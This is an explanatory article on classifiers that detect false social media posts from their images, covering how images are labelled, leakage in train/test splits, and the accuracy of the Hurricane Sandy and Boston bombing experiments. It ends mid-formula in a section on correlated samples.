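# Detecting False Posts from Their Images: Early Classifiers, Image Credibility Models and Why They Fail on New Events

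## What counts as a fake image and how detectors are tested

Image-based detection of false posts, a branch of research on online misinformation, estimates how likely a social media post is to be true from its attached picture. This estimate is called image credibility. The work goes back to 2013, with tweets about Hurricane Sandy, which had struck the east coast of the United States the year before. The first detectors relied on simple properties of the tweet and its author, and some later ones are neural networks that use only the picture. Much of the data comes from Twitter (now X) and Weibo, a similar Chinese platform.

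Researchers usually have journalists in mind as the users of these detectors. After a disaster or an attack, newsrooms search social media for eyewitness pictures and hurry to publish before their rivals. *Verifying Information with Multimedia Content on Twitter*, in which Boididou, Middleton and colleagues compare three automated methods, describes this as the setting where the risk of false content spreading widely is highest. Researchers use "event" to mean one news occurrence and the posts they collect around it. To be useful to a newsroom, a detector has to work on an event that began an hour ago, which it has not been trained on.

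### How an image gets its label

Most researchers in this field label an image real or fake according to whether the post it accompanies is true. Fact-checkers, a news agency or a platform's rumour committee make that judgement about the post. *Image Credibility Analysis with Effective Domain Transferred Deep Networks* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2016) defines a fake image as one attached to a fake tweet. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2019) calls the same thing a "fake-news image", which is the better term because most people take "fake image" to mean a doctored one.

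The same image file can therefore carry opposite labels. A photograph of soldiers guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier is genuine in its original context, but it is a fake-news image in the 2012 posts that presented it as a scene from Hurricane Sandy. Boididou and colleagues leave out posts that expose a false picture or joke about it, so a tweet warning readers about the mix-up would be labeled neither true nor fake.

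The definition therefore covers pictures that have little in common:

- **Altered pictures.** Qi and colleagues show a G-20 scene into which somebody pasted Vladimir Putin, so that he sits in the middle seat in intense discussion with other leaders.
- **Out-of-context photographs**, which nobody has altered but which come with a false claim about what, where or when they show. A photograph of a 2009 plane crash in New York circulated in 2014 as the wreck of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370.
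- **Staged or artistic images.** Jin and colleagues cite a picture of a kind girl helping a homeless old man, which turned out to be posed for commercial purposes. A digital artwork passed for a photograph of the solar eclipse of March 2015.
- **Generated images**, which a generative model produced from a text prompt or from random noise.

Cao, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Visual Content in Fake News Detection*, already put generated pictures in the same class as altered ones. They also describe a subtler case, in which a genuine photograph is presented with the correct place and date and only the interpretation is false. For example, people shared a picture of Hillary Clinton stumbling as evidence of failing health.

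AI-generated pictures now circulate alongside the older types of fake image. After US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid on 3 January 2026, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact concluded that a widely shared picture of him being led away from a plane was AI-generated. RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that old images were also being recycled in posts about the raid.

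### Altered, generated or false

Whether the picture in such a post was altered, whether a generative model produced it, and whether the post's claim is true are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A newspaper that brightens a photograph has altered it without making its caption false. The MH370 picture is unaltered and came from a camera, yet the claim posted with it was false. The Maduro picture is a harder case, because the capture it appears to show did happen. If a post with that picture reads only "Maduro is in US custody", the statement is true, but the picture is no evidence for it. Boididou and colleagues would count the post as fake, since their definition includes computer-generated imagery presented as real.

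Phones now apply AI enhancement to pictures as they take them, which makes the distinction between altered and unaltered images less clear. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) deliberately count these photographs as real in *TrueFake*, a collection of 600,000 real and generated images.

Image forensics is used to find altered images, and synthetic-image detectors are used to find generated ones. Image credibility models are used to predict whether a post's claim is true, which they can only do indirectly. A model that receives the picture without its caption must give the 2009 crash photograph the same score whether the caption names New York or MH370. It can only use tendencies, such as the one that Jin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both observe: fake-news images are more eye-catching than the pictures in true posts about the same kind of event. Such a tendency may hold for one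 storm and fail for the next, so how researchers test these models matters a great deal.

### Classifiers, features and neural networks

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here true and false posts. Its designers supply examples with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the sorting rule until it reproduces those labels as closely as it can. The rule's inputs, called features, are measured properties of the post, the user or the image. For a tweet, these might include the number of words and hashtags and the account's age and number of followers.

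Choosing features by hand works well enough for text and accounts but is much harder for pictures, so researchers turned to the convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns its own features from labelled examples. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. Each filter gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it matches a simple pattern such as an edge. Further layers combine edges into textures and textures into objects, pooling layers shrink the results along the way, and the last layer turns what remains into a probability for each category. To set the numbers in the filters, the training algorithm measures the error on labelled pictures, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

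AlexNet, an early and much-copied CNN, has more than 60 million parameters to set, and Jin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to train such a network on a few thousand images. Researchers usually turn to transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task to help with another. In the first stage, called pretraining, they train the network on a large collection made for some other purpose, most often ImageNet, where people have labelled pictures with 1,000 categories of object.

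Researchers can leave a network pretrained on ImageNet as it is and feed its outputs to a simple classifier, or they can fine-tune it by replacing the last layer with one that has two outputs, true and false, and continuing training on the smaller set of news pictures. When Qi and colleagues tried both with a CNN called VGG on Weibo posts, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 72.1 to 75.4 percent. Jin and colleagues argue that ImageNet is a poor preparation because a network trained on it learns to recognise objects, and a burning building can appear in a true post as easily as in a false one.

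### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Boididou and colleagues imagine a journalist who receives the 500 top trending images on Twitter during an event like Hurricane Sandy, when false pictures outnumbered real ones by two to one. That gives 333 fake images and 167 real ones. Their best combination of methods had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, which corresponds to roughly these counts:

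| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually fake | 270 | 63 | 333 |
| Actually real | 59 | 108 | 167 |
| Total | 329 | 171 | 500 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (270 + 108) / 500, or 0.76. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are fake, 270 / 329 = 0.82. Recall is the share of fake images that the detector catches, 270 / 333 = 0.81. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are:

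F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

Precision, accuracy and recall are easy to mix up. Boididou and colleagues themselves report 90 errors and 273 fakes caught, figures that follow from treating the precision of 0.82 as if it were also the accuracy and the recall. The table shows 122 errors. Of the 171 images that pass the filter and reach the journalist, 63 (more than a third) are fake.

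A score is also hard to interpret without knowing the mix of true and false posts in the test data. On these 500 images, a rule that flags every image as fake would have perfect recall, accuracy and precision of 0.67, and an F1 of 0.80. That F1 is almost as high as the detector's, even though the rule mislabels every genuine photograph. Some researchers avoid this problem by balancing their data. Jin and colleagues used 7,308 fake and 7,308 real images, so blind guessing scores about 50 percent and can't account for a higher score.

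A detector may score well on a test because of leakage rather than because it works. Leakage is information in the training data that gives away test answers and would be missing in real use. The amount of leakage depends on how researchers split their data into training and test sets.

### Three ways to divide the data

Suppose a small collection covers three events: a flood, a bombing and an eclipse. Each event has one genuine picture and one false one, and two people have posted each picture. That makes four posts per event and twelve in all.

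A **random split** picks the test posts by chance. If it picks three of the twelve, each has a 9 in 11 chance that the other post with the same picture is in the training data. A classifier can then score well just by matching pictures it was trained on. Retweets make the overlap worse, as they did in the Hurricane Sandy data of 2013. The test does resemble one real situation, in which new copies appear of pictures that fact-checkers have already judged, but a plain search for duplicates would be enough there.

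An **image-disjoint split** keeps all posts of a picture on the same side. The test might consist of every post of the false flood picture and the genuine bombing picture. The training data then contains no copies of the test pictures, but it still contains other posts about the flood and the bombing. A fact-checker faces a similar task on the third day of a flood, after labelling many pictures and receiving a new one. The classifier can still use shortcuts. If most of the flood pictures in training were false, muddy water becomes a sign of falsehood, and the classifier may be picking up the topic. Jin and colleagues removed duplicate images, then put nine tenths of the rest into training and one tenth into the test. This aims to separate images but does nothing to separate events.

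In an **event-disjoint split**, the classifier trains on the flood and the bombing and is tested only on the eclipse. A newsroom faces the same situation in the first hour of a new story. This split measures cross-event generalisation, which is how well a classifier does on events absent from its training. With few events, the result depends heavily on which one is held out, so Boididou and colleagues used leave-one-event-out cross-validation. They trained on 16 of their 17 events and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each event had been held out once.

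How the data is split for testing can change whether a detector appears to work. One team in the comparison tried features based on how often particular words occur in a tweet. On the development data, these performed very well in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes events, but very poorly when the team held out one event at a time for testing. Few words recur from one event to the next, so the classifier had learned the vocabulary of particular stories.

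Event-disjoint splits have practical difficulties too. Old photographs are sometimes reused for new events, as when a decade-old picture of two children in Vietnam resurfaced in 2015 as a scene from the Nepal earthquake. If such a picture appears under two events in the same collection, it can end up in both the training and test sets even when the events are kept apart, so researchers also have to check for repeated images. Many collections lack a list of events. Qi and colleagues had an algorithm sort their posts into 200 clusters and used these to keep events from overlapping between training and test. This is a reasonable substitute, though the algorithm may split one large event across two clusters.

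### Why forensic tools struggle on social media

Researchers look for indirect signs of falsehood despite the long tradition of image forensics. They do this partly because out-of-context photographs contain no alteration to find, and partly because of the platforms where images are posted.

Conventional forensics looks for traces that cameras and editing programs leave in a file. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail within each block. When somebody pastes in a piece of another photograph, its blocks may not line up with the rest, or the rounding may differ. The file's metadata can also record when and where a camera took the picture. Boididou and colleagues point out that Twitter and Facebook remove this metadata and automatically resize and recompress uploaded images. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and recompression applies a new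 grid of blocks to the whole picture. *DF-Net* (2025), a paper on detecting altered images, also describes platform compression and resizing as a loss of valuable forensic information.

To measure the damage done by sharing, Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded 60,000 images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. Facebook shrank any image wider than 720 pixels to that width, and X did the same at 1,200 pixels. On Facebook, a phone photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels would shrink to 720 × 540, about one thirtieth of the original pixels.

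Some detectors of generated images failed almost completely after the images were uploaded to social media. NPR, which compares neighbouring pixels within 2 × 2 squares, caught practically every test image from StyleGAN2, a generator of faces, before upload. It caught practically none after upload to Facebook and only 4 percent after upload to X. X does not alter pictures of 768 × 768 pixels or less, and NPR's results barely changed on generated images that small, which is good evidence that the processing caused the failures. Other methods did far better. A detector built on CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures with their captions, had been trained on data that included compressed images, and its result on the same faces fell only from 94 to 80 percent after upload to Facebook. How much recompression weakens forensic evidence therefore depends on the method and its training.

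Metadata may recover some of its value, because several AI companies now write a marker into the files their models produce. However, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* acknowledges that platforms still commonly strip such records. Platforms are also inconsistent in recognising generated images. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

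Recompression hides most signs of editing, but the damage it leaves can help detect false posts. Qi and colleagues note that an old picture that people have downloaded and uploaded many times usually shows heavier compression damage than a new one. Heavy damage can therefore be a sign that a photograph was circulating before the event it supposedly shows.

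## The Hurricane Sandy classifier of 2013

*Faking Sandy* (Gupta, Lamba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first detector in this line of work. It was meant to separate tweets with fake images of Hurricane Sandy from tweets with real ones, using information about the tweet and the account that posted it but nothing from the image itself. The best classifier was 97 percent accurate, but that figure is much less informative than it looks because most of the tweets with fake images were copies of one another.

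### The tweets and their labels

The team checked Twitter's trending topics every hour and collected tweets about them as people posted them. They then selected the tweets sent between 20 October and 1 November 2012 that contained the words "sandy" and "hurricane". This gave about 1.8 million tweets from 1.2 million users, and about 623,000 of the tweets included a link.

The researchers took their labels from journalists, mainly from a Guardian list that marked the most shared image links as fake or real, and added articles from outlets such as Mashable and The Week. This gave them eight fake images, including two of sharks in flooded streets and one of a stormy New York skyline. They counted any tweet that linked to one of the eight as fake, which made 10,350 tweets from 10,215 users. Another 5,767 tweets linked to real images. The researchers describe no step for removing tweets that linked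 to a fake in order to debunk it, so a tweet warning that a shark photo was fake presumably got the same label as one presenting it as real.

Checking the pictures by hand was slow. In *Verifying Two Suspicious "Street Sharks" During Hurricane Sandy*, Phillips describes how he and Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic searched Google Images until they found the exact fin that somebody had pasted into one of the shark pictures. The other picture used a different shark, and they could call it only "almost certainly fake" until the fact-checking site Snopes found its source the next day.

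The labelled tweets also give a poor idea of how common fakes were. In *How many fake Sandy pictures were really shared on social media*, the article behind the Guardian list, Burgess, Vis and Bruns examined the 50 most tweeted images from the four hours around landfall, which appeared in 19,447 tweets. Only the two shark pictures were fakes meant to deceive, and they accounted for 2,854 tweets, or 15 percent. The true share may be higher, since the researchers suspect that two accounts, since closed, were also spreading fakes. Fakes make up 64 percent of the collection that Gupta and colleagues built. The two samples cover different periods, but a gap this large suggests that the share of fakes depends heavily on which pictures journalists chose to check.

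### How the fakes spread

About 86 percent of the tweets with fake images were retweets. The fakes circulated for roughly 12 hours before they surged on 29 October. A few accounts drove the surge, as 90 percent of all the retweets were of tweets by 30 users.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the fakes had spread from users to their followers. They downloaded the follower lists of everyone who had tweeted a fake, about 10.8 million links, and compared these with the 10,508 links between a retweeter and the person retweeted. Only 1,215 links appeared in both sets, an overlap they report as 11 percent. They conclude that in a crisis people pass on what they find through search and trending topics, whether or not they follow the person who posted it.

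The overlap figure may be too low, though, because Twitter's data normally credits a retweet to the original author, even when the user saw it through a friend. If Ann passes on a shark picture she saw through Bob's retweet, the data connects her to the stranger who first posted it, not to Bob.

### Features and results

The classifiers received 25 features, 7 about the user and 18 about the tweet:

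| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| User | Number of accounts followed; number of followers; ratio of the two; number of Twitter lists that include the user; age of the account; whether the profile has a link; whether Twitter has verified the user |
| Tweet: length and punctuation | Characters; words; capital letters; whether there is a question mark, and how many; whether there is an exclamation mark, and how many |
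| Tweet: wording | First-, second- and third-person pronouns; number of positive words; number of negative words; happy emoticon; sad emoticon |
| Tweet: Twitter conventions | Number of mentions of other users; hashtags; links; retweets |

None of these features describes the picture; classifiers that use the pixels came later. The authors considered traditional image analysis too slow and resource-intensive for a problem that needs an immediate response. Replacing the shark image with a genuine photograph of the same street, without changing the tweet, would therefore not change the classifier's output.

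The team compared two standard algorithms, a decision tree and naive Bayes. A decision tree classifies a tweet by applying a series of tests to its features, for example whether it has more than ten capital letters and then whether it has a hashtag. The training algorithm chooses each test to separate the fake tweets from the real ones as cleanly as possible. Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature's value is among fake tweets and among real ones, then multiplies these estimates together as if the features were unrelated.

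To balance the data, the team picked 5,767 of the fake tweets at random to match the 5,767 real ones, so guessing would score about 50 percent. They tested with 10-fold cross-validation, which is a random split repeated ten times. It divides the 11,534 tweets into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and continues until every part has served once as the test. The accuracies were:

| | Decision tree | Naive Bayes |
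|---|---|---|
| Tweet features | 97.65% | 91.97% |
| User features | 53.24% | 56.32% |
| Both | 96.65% | 91.52% |

User features barely beat guessing, and adding them to the tweet features made both classifiers slightly worse. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a tweet's content is a good guide to whether its image is real. But retweeting would produce the same pattern. A retweet repeats the original text, so its tweet features hardly change, but it comes from a different account with its own age and follower count. A classifier can therefore recognise a copy from its tweet features but not from its user features.

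### What retweets do to the score

"Faking Sandy" acknowledges that the high accuracy "may be attributed to the similar nature of many tweets", since many tweets in the data are retweets of others. The paper does not estimate the size of the effect, but its figures allow a rough calculation.

If a user tweets "Shark in our street!! #Sandy" with a link to one of the shark pictures and another user retweets it, both tweets have the same numbers of words, exclamation marks, hashtags and links. They also have the same label, because it depends only on the link. If one tweet is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the decision tree can classify the test tweet correctly by repeating the label it learned for those counts.

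With ten folds, the copy has about a 90 percent chance of being in the training data, because nine of the ten parts are used for training. If a tweet has *k* copies, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is about

1 − 0.1^*k*

which is 99 percent for two copies and 99.9 percent for three.

Many of the Sandy tweets had far more copies than that. Of the 10,350 fake tweets, 86 percent, or about 8,900, were retweets, and 90 percent of those, about 8,000, repeated tweets by the 30 most copied users. Balancing the data kept 56 percent of the fake tweets, so roughly 4,460 of these copies would be among the 5,767 fake tweets in the experiment. That is 77 percent of them, an average of about 150 copies for each of the 30 users. Even if each user had written five different tweets, each tweet would have about 30 copies, and some would almost certainly be in the training data whenever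 another was in the test data.

A classifier that had only memorised its training tweets could do very well on this test. Suppose it gets every test tweet with a copy in the training data right and guesses on the rest. If *c* is the share of test tweets with such a copy, then

accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*) / 2

If *c* is 77 percent, the accuracy is 88.5 percent, and if *c* is 86 percent, it is 93 percent. To reach 97.65 percent, *c* would have to be about 95 percent. These figures assume that people retweeted the real images as heavily as the fakes, but the study does not report whether they did. Memorised copies could account for most of the margin over guessing, though the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much they did.

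Tests on other collections show that the effect of copies varies a lot. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found duplicate posts in 18 of 20 social media datasets. In the five misinformation datasets, models correctly classified about 99 percent of the test posts that had an exact duplicate in the training data. The researchers then removed every training post that was identical or nearly identical to a test post. On Twitter16, a collection of 818 tweets, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 50.2 percent, although duplicates and near-duplicates made up less than a tenth of the collection. On a set of Weibo rumours with a much larger share of near-duplicates, accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 91.0 percent.

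A high score may be misleading even after duplicates are removed. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles in which 19 percent of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the duplicates lowered the F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.987. All the real articles came from one news agency, so a classifier could still recognise the agency's house style. Classifiers trained on this collection could hardly tell true from false when Verma tested them on short political statements from another source.

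The Sandy data has a second, related problem, which is dependence between training and test samples. Removing every retweet would deal with the duplicates, but the remaining tweets would still link to the same eight fake images from the same storm. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), a survey of errors in 17 scientific fields, treats duplicates and dependence as separate types of leakage. Its example of dependence is a medical study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had different samples from the same patients in its training and test sets.

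Rerunning the experiment without retweets would show how much the first problem matters, but Gupta and colleagues don't report doing this. In *Challenges of Computational Verification in Social Multimedia* (2014), Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to replicate the result on their own collection of Sandy tweets and reached at most 81 percent.

### What the 97 percent measures

The 97 percent figure measures how well a classifier recognises more tweets about pictures that journalists have already judged, during a storm it was trained on. Kapoor and Narayanan accept dependence between training and test data when the same dependence exists in the situation the claim is about. By that standard, the test would be fair for a tool that only looks for more copies of known fakes during the same storm.

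The team's list of links would be enough for that job, since it labels every tweet in the collection without error. A classifier might help when a user uploads a known fake under a new link, but the collection can't be used to test this, because every tweet in it has a link from the list.

The test does not measure how well the classifier handles a new picture from the same storm, let alone one from another event. It also does not measure whether the classifier can detect an altered image, since the classifier receives no information about the image.

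Balancing the data also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. If 15 percent of tweets linked to fakes, the share that Burgess and colleagues found, 150 of every 1,000 tweets would do so. A classifier that was right about 97.65 percent of both fake and real images would flag about 146 of these, along with about 20 of the 850 tweets with real images, so roughly one warning in eight would be wrong.

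### How the press reported it

The study won a best paper award at its workshop, and journalists began covering it in July 2013. Craig Silverman, writing for Poynter (2013), a US journalism institute, gave the accuracy as "up to 97 percent" in his fourth paragraph and put the study's caveat about retweets in brackets near the end. The Loop's *Identifying fake images on Twitter* (2013) repeated the 97 percent figure with no caveat.

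Gupta and colleagues had decided against analyzing images for signs of manipulation, but press coverage could easily have led some readers to think that their software inspected photographs. PetaPixel's *Researchers Take Aim at Automatically Detecting Photo Fakes on Twitter* (2013) opened with a composite of the Statue of Liberty and a storm cloud and presented the research as a way to catch such fakes. WAN-IFRA, a trade body for news publishers, reported that the Associated Press used "similar software" by Hany Farid, a researcher at Dartmouth College, but Farid's software does look for signs of manipulation in the image.

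Patrick Meier, who worked on technology for disaster response at a research institute in Qatar, had covered the study on his blog, iRevolutions, a few days before Poynter did. Meier quoted the caveat but still called the accuracy remarkable. He also wrote that 30 users had posted 90 percent of the retweets, but those 30 wrote the tweets that others retweeted. They can't have posted most of the retweets themselves, because the 10,350 tweets came from 10,215 users, or about one each.

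*Analyzing and Measuring the Spread of Fake Content on Twitter during High Impact Events* (2014), the researchers' summary of their own work, repeats the 97.65 percent figure without the caveat. They had planned a browser plug-in to detect fake images in real time. *TweetCred* (2014) describes a broader real-time tool that rated the credibility of each tweet on a user's timeline from 1 to 7.

A reader of Meier's post asked whether the method was any use during an event, "when it really matters" and there is much less data. Meier replied that developers need past data to train a classifier and can then run it live on new events. This works only if the signs that identify fakes in one event also identify them in the next. Gupta and colleagues had data from a single storm and left studying more events for future work.

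## The 2014 retest: trained on Hurricane Sandy, tested on the Boston bombing

In April 2014, about a year after "Faking Sandy", Boididou and colleagues presented classifiers that they had trained on tweets about Hurricane Sandy and tested on tweets about the Boston Marathon bombing. When the training and test tweets were both about Sandy, the best classifier was right 81 percent of the time. On the Boston tweets, the classifiers were right between 50 and 59 percent of the time, and the researchers put the accuracy of guessing at 50 percent.

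The Boston bombs exploded on 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring an estimated 264. Three days later the FBI released photographs and a video of two suspects. During the hunt, social media users shared pictures of people who had nothing to do with the attack. Two innocent spectators appeared on newspaper covers as suspects. Twitter users also spread rumours accusing a missing student, who was found dead days later.

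### How the team built the two collections

The team started from seed images, which outside sources had already identified as real or fake. For Sandy, they took these from articles in outlets such as Mashable and The Atlantic. For Boston, a picture counted as real if it showed one of the actual suspects and fake if it showed somebody else. A Boston fake could therefore be an ordinary photograph used out of context, such as a snapshot of a spectator carrying a bag, whereas the shark picture from Sandy had been altered.

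The researchers then searched for old tweets through Topsy, a service that indexed Twitter, using keywords such as "hurricane" and "Boston suspect". Instead of matching links, as Gupta and colleagues had done, they compared the pictures themselves, which also catches copies uploaded under a new link:

1. An algorithm called SURF finds distinctive points in a picture, such as corners, and describes the pixels around each one.
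2. A second algorithm, VLAD, combines these descriptions into one list of numbers for the whole picture.
3. The program compresses the lists, so that it can search hundreds of thousands of them quickly, and looks for the seed image closest to each tweeted picture.
4. If the two are similar enough, the tweet gets the seed image's label.

The team set a high similarity threshold to avoid false matches, then checked the matches by hand. For Sandy, they removed about 5 percent of the matches, which were irrelevant.

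| | Hurricane Sandy | Boston bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 20 October to 1 November 2012 | 15 to 22 April 2013 |
| Tweets with images | 343,939 | 112,449 |
| Fake seed images | 16 | 18 |
| Real seed images | 70 | 22 |
| Tweets with a fake image | 10,757 | 281 |
| Tweets with a real image | 3,540 | 460 |
| Share of fakes among labelled tweets | 75% | 38% |

The Boston collection is small because most tweets with pictures carried the hashtag #prayforBoston and expressed sympathy, without showing any suspect. The researchers also found that the fake Sandy pictures were gradually disappearing as users deleted them or Twitter suspended them, so a collection made after an event includes only the fakes that remain online.

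### Three tests, each stricter than the last

The classifiers received the same 25 features as in 2013, except that the number of tweets a user had posted replaced the age of the account. Again, none of them describes the picture. The team tried three algorithms: a decision tree of the type Gupta and colleagues had used, a random forest, and K*. A random forest trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. K* stores the training tweets and labels a new tweet according to the ones it most resembles.

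For the random split, the researchers reduced the number of fake Sandy tweets to match the number of real ones and ran 10-fold cross-validation. For the image-disjoint split, they chose the training images at random. The last test is an event-disjoint split, with Sandy used for training and Boston for testing.

| Features | Classifier | Random split (Sandy) | Image-disjoint split (Sandy) | Sandy to Boston |
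|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | Decision tree | 81.41% | 73.79% | 55.05% |
| Tweet | K* | 81.28% | 75.30% | 50.01% |
| Tweet | Random forest | 80.59% | 74.02% | 58.75% |
| User | Decision tree | 67.72% | 51.06% | 50.12% |
| User | K* | 71.16% | 62.29% | 50.10% |
| User | Random forest | 70.15% | 63.10% | 51.03% |
| Both | Decision tree | 80.68% | 65.06% | 54.10% |
| Both | K* | 81.38% | 53.31% | 50.97% |
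| Both | Random forest | 80.94% | 65.96% | 58.78% |

Taking the best classifier in each case, the losses in percentage points are:

| Features | Lost when the images are new | Lost in addition when the event is new | Left above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 6.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| User | 8.1 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Both | 15.4 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

With tweet features, switching to a new event lowered accuracy far more than switching to new images. A researcher who tested only on the image-disjoint split would have reported 75 percent accuracy and had little reason to expect 59 percent on a new event.

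Adding user features to the tweet features made almost no difference in the random split, but in the image-disjoint split it lowered accuracy by 8 to 22 points, depending on the algorithm. The researchers do not explain this drop. Each picture may have circulated among a particular group of accounts, so that follower counts would have helped the classifier recognise the training pictures but made it less accurate on others.

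Boston was not simply a harder event. When the team trained and tested on Boston tweets with a random split, the best result was again 81 percent. The features could separate true from false within either event, but the rule learned from the storm did not work for the manhunt. (The score for K* with tweet features is 81.28 percent for both events, which may be a copying error, but the decision tree with all features reached 81.25 percent on Boston.)

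### The missing 16 points

The random split on Sandy nearly repeats the 2013 experiment, but accuracy was 81 percent, compared with the 97 percent Gupta and colleagues had reported. Boididou and colleagues write that a different collection of tweets could explain some of the gap, and call for reproducible research. They put a first version of their code online.

They do not say how many of their tweets were retweets, and fewer copies alone would lower the score. Their collection also had twice as many fake images, so there was more variety to learn. Either difference might explain the gap, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects. Boididou et al. (2017) later concluded that training and testing on the same event had given an "overly optimistic sense of accuracy", a conclusion that also applies to the 81 percent.

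### Is 50 percent the right baseline?

The researchers compare the Boston scores with a random baseline of 50 percent, which is correct if the test set held equal numbers of fake and real tweets. They say they balanced the training data and the cross-validation on Sandy, but not whether they balanced the Boston test set. If they used all 741 Boston tweets, labeling every tweet "real" would score 62 percent (460 of 741), which is higher than every classifier's score in the last column.

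The scores themselves offer a clue. Suppose a classifier has learned nothing useful and answers "fake" for a share *q* of the tweets, whatever they contain. On the full Boston set its expected accuracy is

0.38*q* + 0.62(1 − *q*) = 0.62 − 0.24*q*

which can fall anywhere between 38 and 62 percent. On a balanced set it is 50 percent for every value of *q*. Five of the nine scores lie within about one point of 50, which is easier to explain if the set was balanced.

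No whole number of correct answers out of 741 or fewer gives a score of 50.01 percent, so the score must be an average over several runs. Each run may have used a new balanced sample of Boston tweets, or new training tweets from Sandy with the same Boston set. A balanced test set seems more likely, but the paper doesn't specify which was used.

The description of the image-disjoint test has the same gap. Three quarters of the labelled Sandy tweets had fake images. If that test set was unbalanced, a model that always answered "fake" could have scored around 75 percent, about the same as the best classifier. The exact figure would depend on which images were drawn.

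### Why a classifier fails on a new event

Let *x* stand for the features of a post and *y* for its label, true or fake. P(*x*) describes how often each combination of features occurs. P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each label for a post with those features, and it is what a classifier tries to estimate. Together they describe the data completely:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*)

Either factor can change from one event to the next.

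**The inputs change.** Sandy tweets accompanied pictures of floods, sharks and storm clouds, and Boston tweets accompanied pictures of men in a crowd. A tweet that accuses somebody will often contain "he" or "him", which are less common in tweets about flooded streets. Suppose only 20 of the Sandy training tweets used such a word. The classifier's estimate for these tweets would then rest on 20 examples, and if a third of the Boston tweets used one, a third of its predictions would depend on that poor estimate. Here P(*x*) has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. P(*y*|*x*) might be the same in both events, but the classifier had few examples from which to learn it for the inputs that are common in Boston. The problem is at least as severe for a classifier that receives the picture, since it could not learn about faces from storm photographs.

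More data can fix this if it is varied enough. Another 10,000 tweets about Sandy would hardly help, but tweets about other manhunts and attacks would cover the part of the range missing from the Sandy data.

**The same cue can mean different things in different events.** During Sandy, a question mark might have come from a user doubting a picture ("A shark on the highway??"). During the Boston manhunt, it might have come from a user passing on the FBI's pictures ("Does anyone know these men?"). If 70 percent of tweets with question marks were fake in the storm and 30 percent in the manhunt, a classifier that learned from the storm to label all such tweets fake would be wrong about 70 percent of them in Boston. This kind of change in P(*y*|*x*) is called concept shift.

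These percentages are invented, but there is real evidence that another cue reversed. Boididou and colleagues suggested that future classifiers use the time between the start of an event and the tweet. Gupta, Lamba and colleagues compared this timing for the same two events in *Analyzing and Measuring the Spread of Fake Content on Twitter*. Among the 20 most popular tweets about the bombing, only false or irrelevant ones circulated for the first seven or eight hours, and true ones began to spread after that. The fake Sandy pictures, however, spread slowly at first. A classifier that learned from Sandy to label late tweets as false would therefore have mislabeled the true tweets about the bombing.

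More data from past events can't fully fix this. More Sandy tweets would only reinforce a rule that fails elsewhere. With tweets from both events, the 70 and 30 percent would average out to 50, and the classifier would give question marks no weight. That would prevent the error but also discard a cue that worked within each event. To use the cue, the classifier would need either a feature that identifies the kind of event or labelled posts from the new event.

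**The share of fakes changes.** Fakes made up 75 percent of the labelled tweets for Sandy and 38 percent for Boston. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is fake are

P(fake|*x*) / P(true|*x*) = [P(*x*|fake) / P(*x*|true)] × [P(fake) / P(true)]

If a style of tweet is twice as common among fakes as among true posts in both events, the odds that such a tweet is fake are 2 × 10,757 / 3,540 for Sandy, or about 6 to 1, and 2 × 281 / 460 for Boston, or about 1.2 to 1. That makes 86 percent of such tweets fake for Sandy and 55 percent for Boston. A single factor corrects this change in P(*y*|*x*) for every tweet, but it depends on the share of fakes, which nobody knows in the first hour of a new event.

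A change in the share of fakes was probably not the main cause of the Boston result, at least if the team balanced both the training and the test data. In other tests, it has explained most of the loss. Verma trained a classifier on news articles about some topics and tested it on others, where 12 percent of the articles were fake instead of 46 percent. The F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.807. It rose to 0.943 when Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original share, so the change in share accounted for roughly three quarters of the drop. The rest of the drop occurred because the classifier was worse at telling fake articles from real ones on the new topics. DistilBERT, a larger neural network, did better than the simple classifier on familiar topics but reached only 0.689 on the new ones after the same correction.

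**The 10,757 fake Sandy tweets contain only 16 different fake images**, an average of 672 tweets per image. A pattern that seems to distinguish fake tweets may instead reflect how people write about a particular image, such as a picture of a shark.

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the effect. If *k* images have *m* tweets each, and tweets with the same image resemble one another with a correlation *r*, the collection is worth about

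*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

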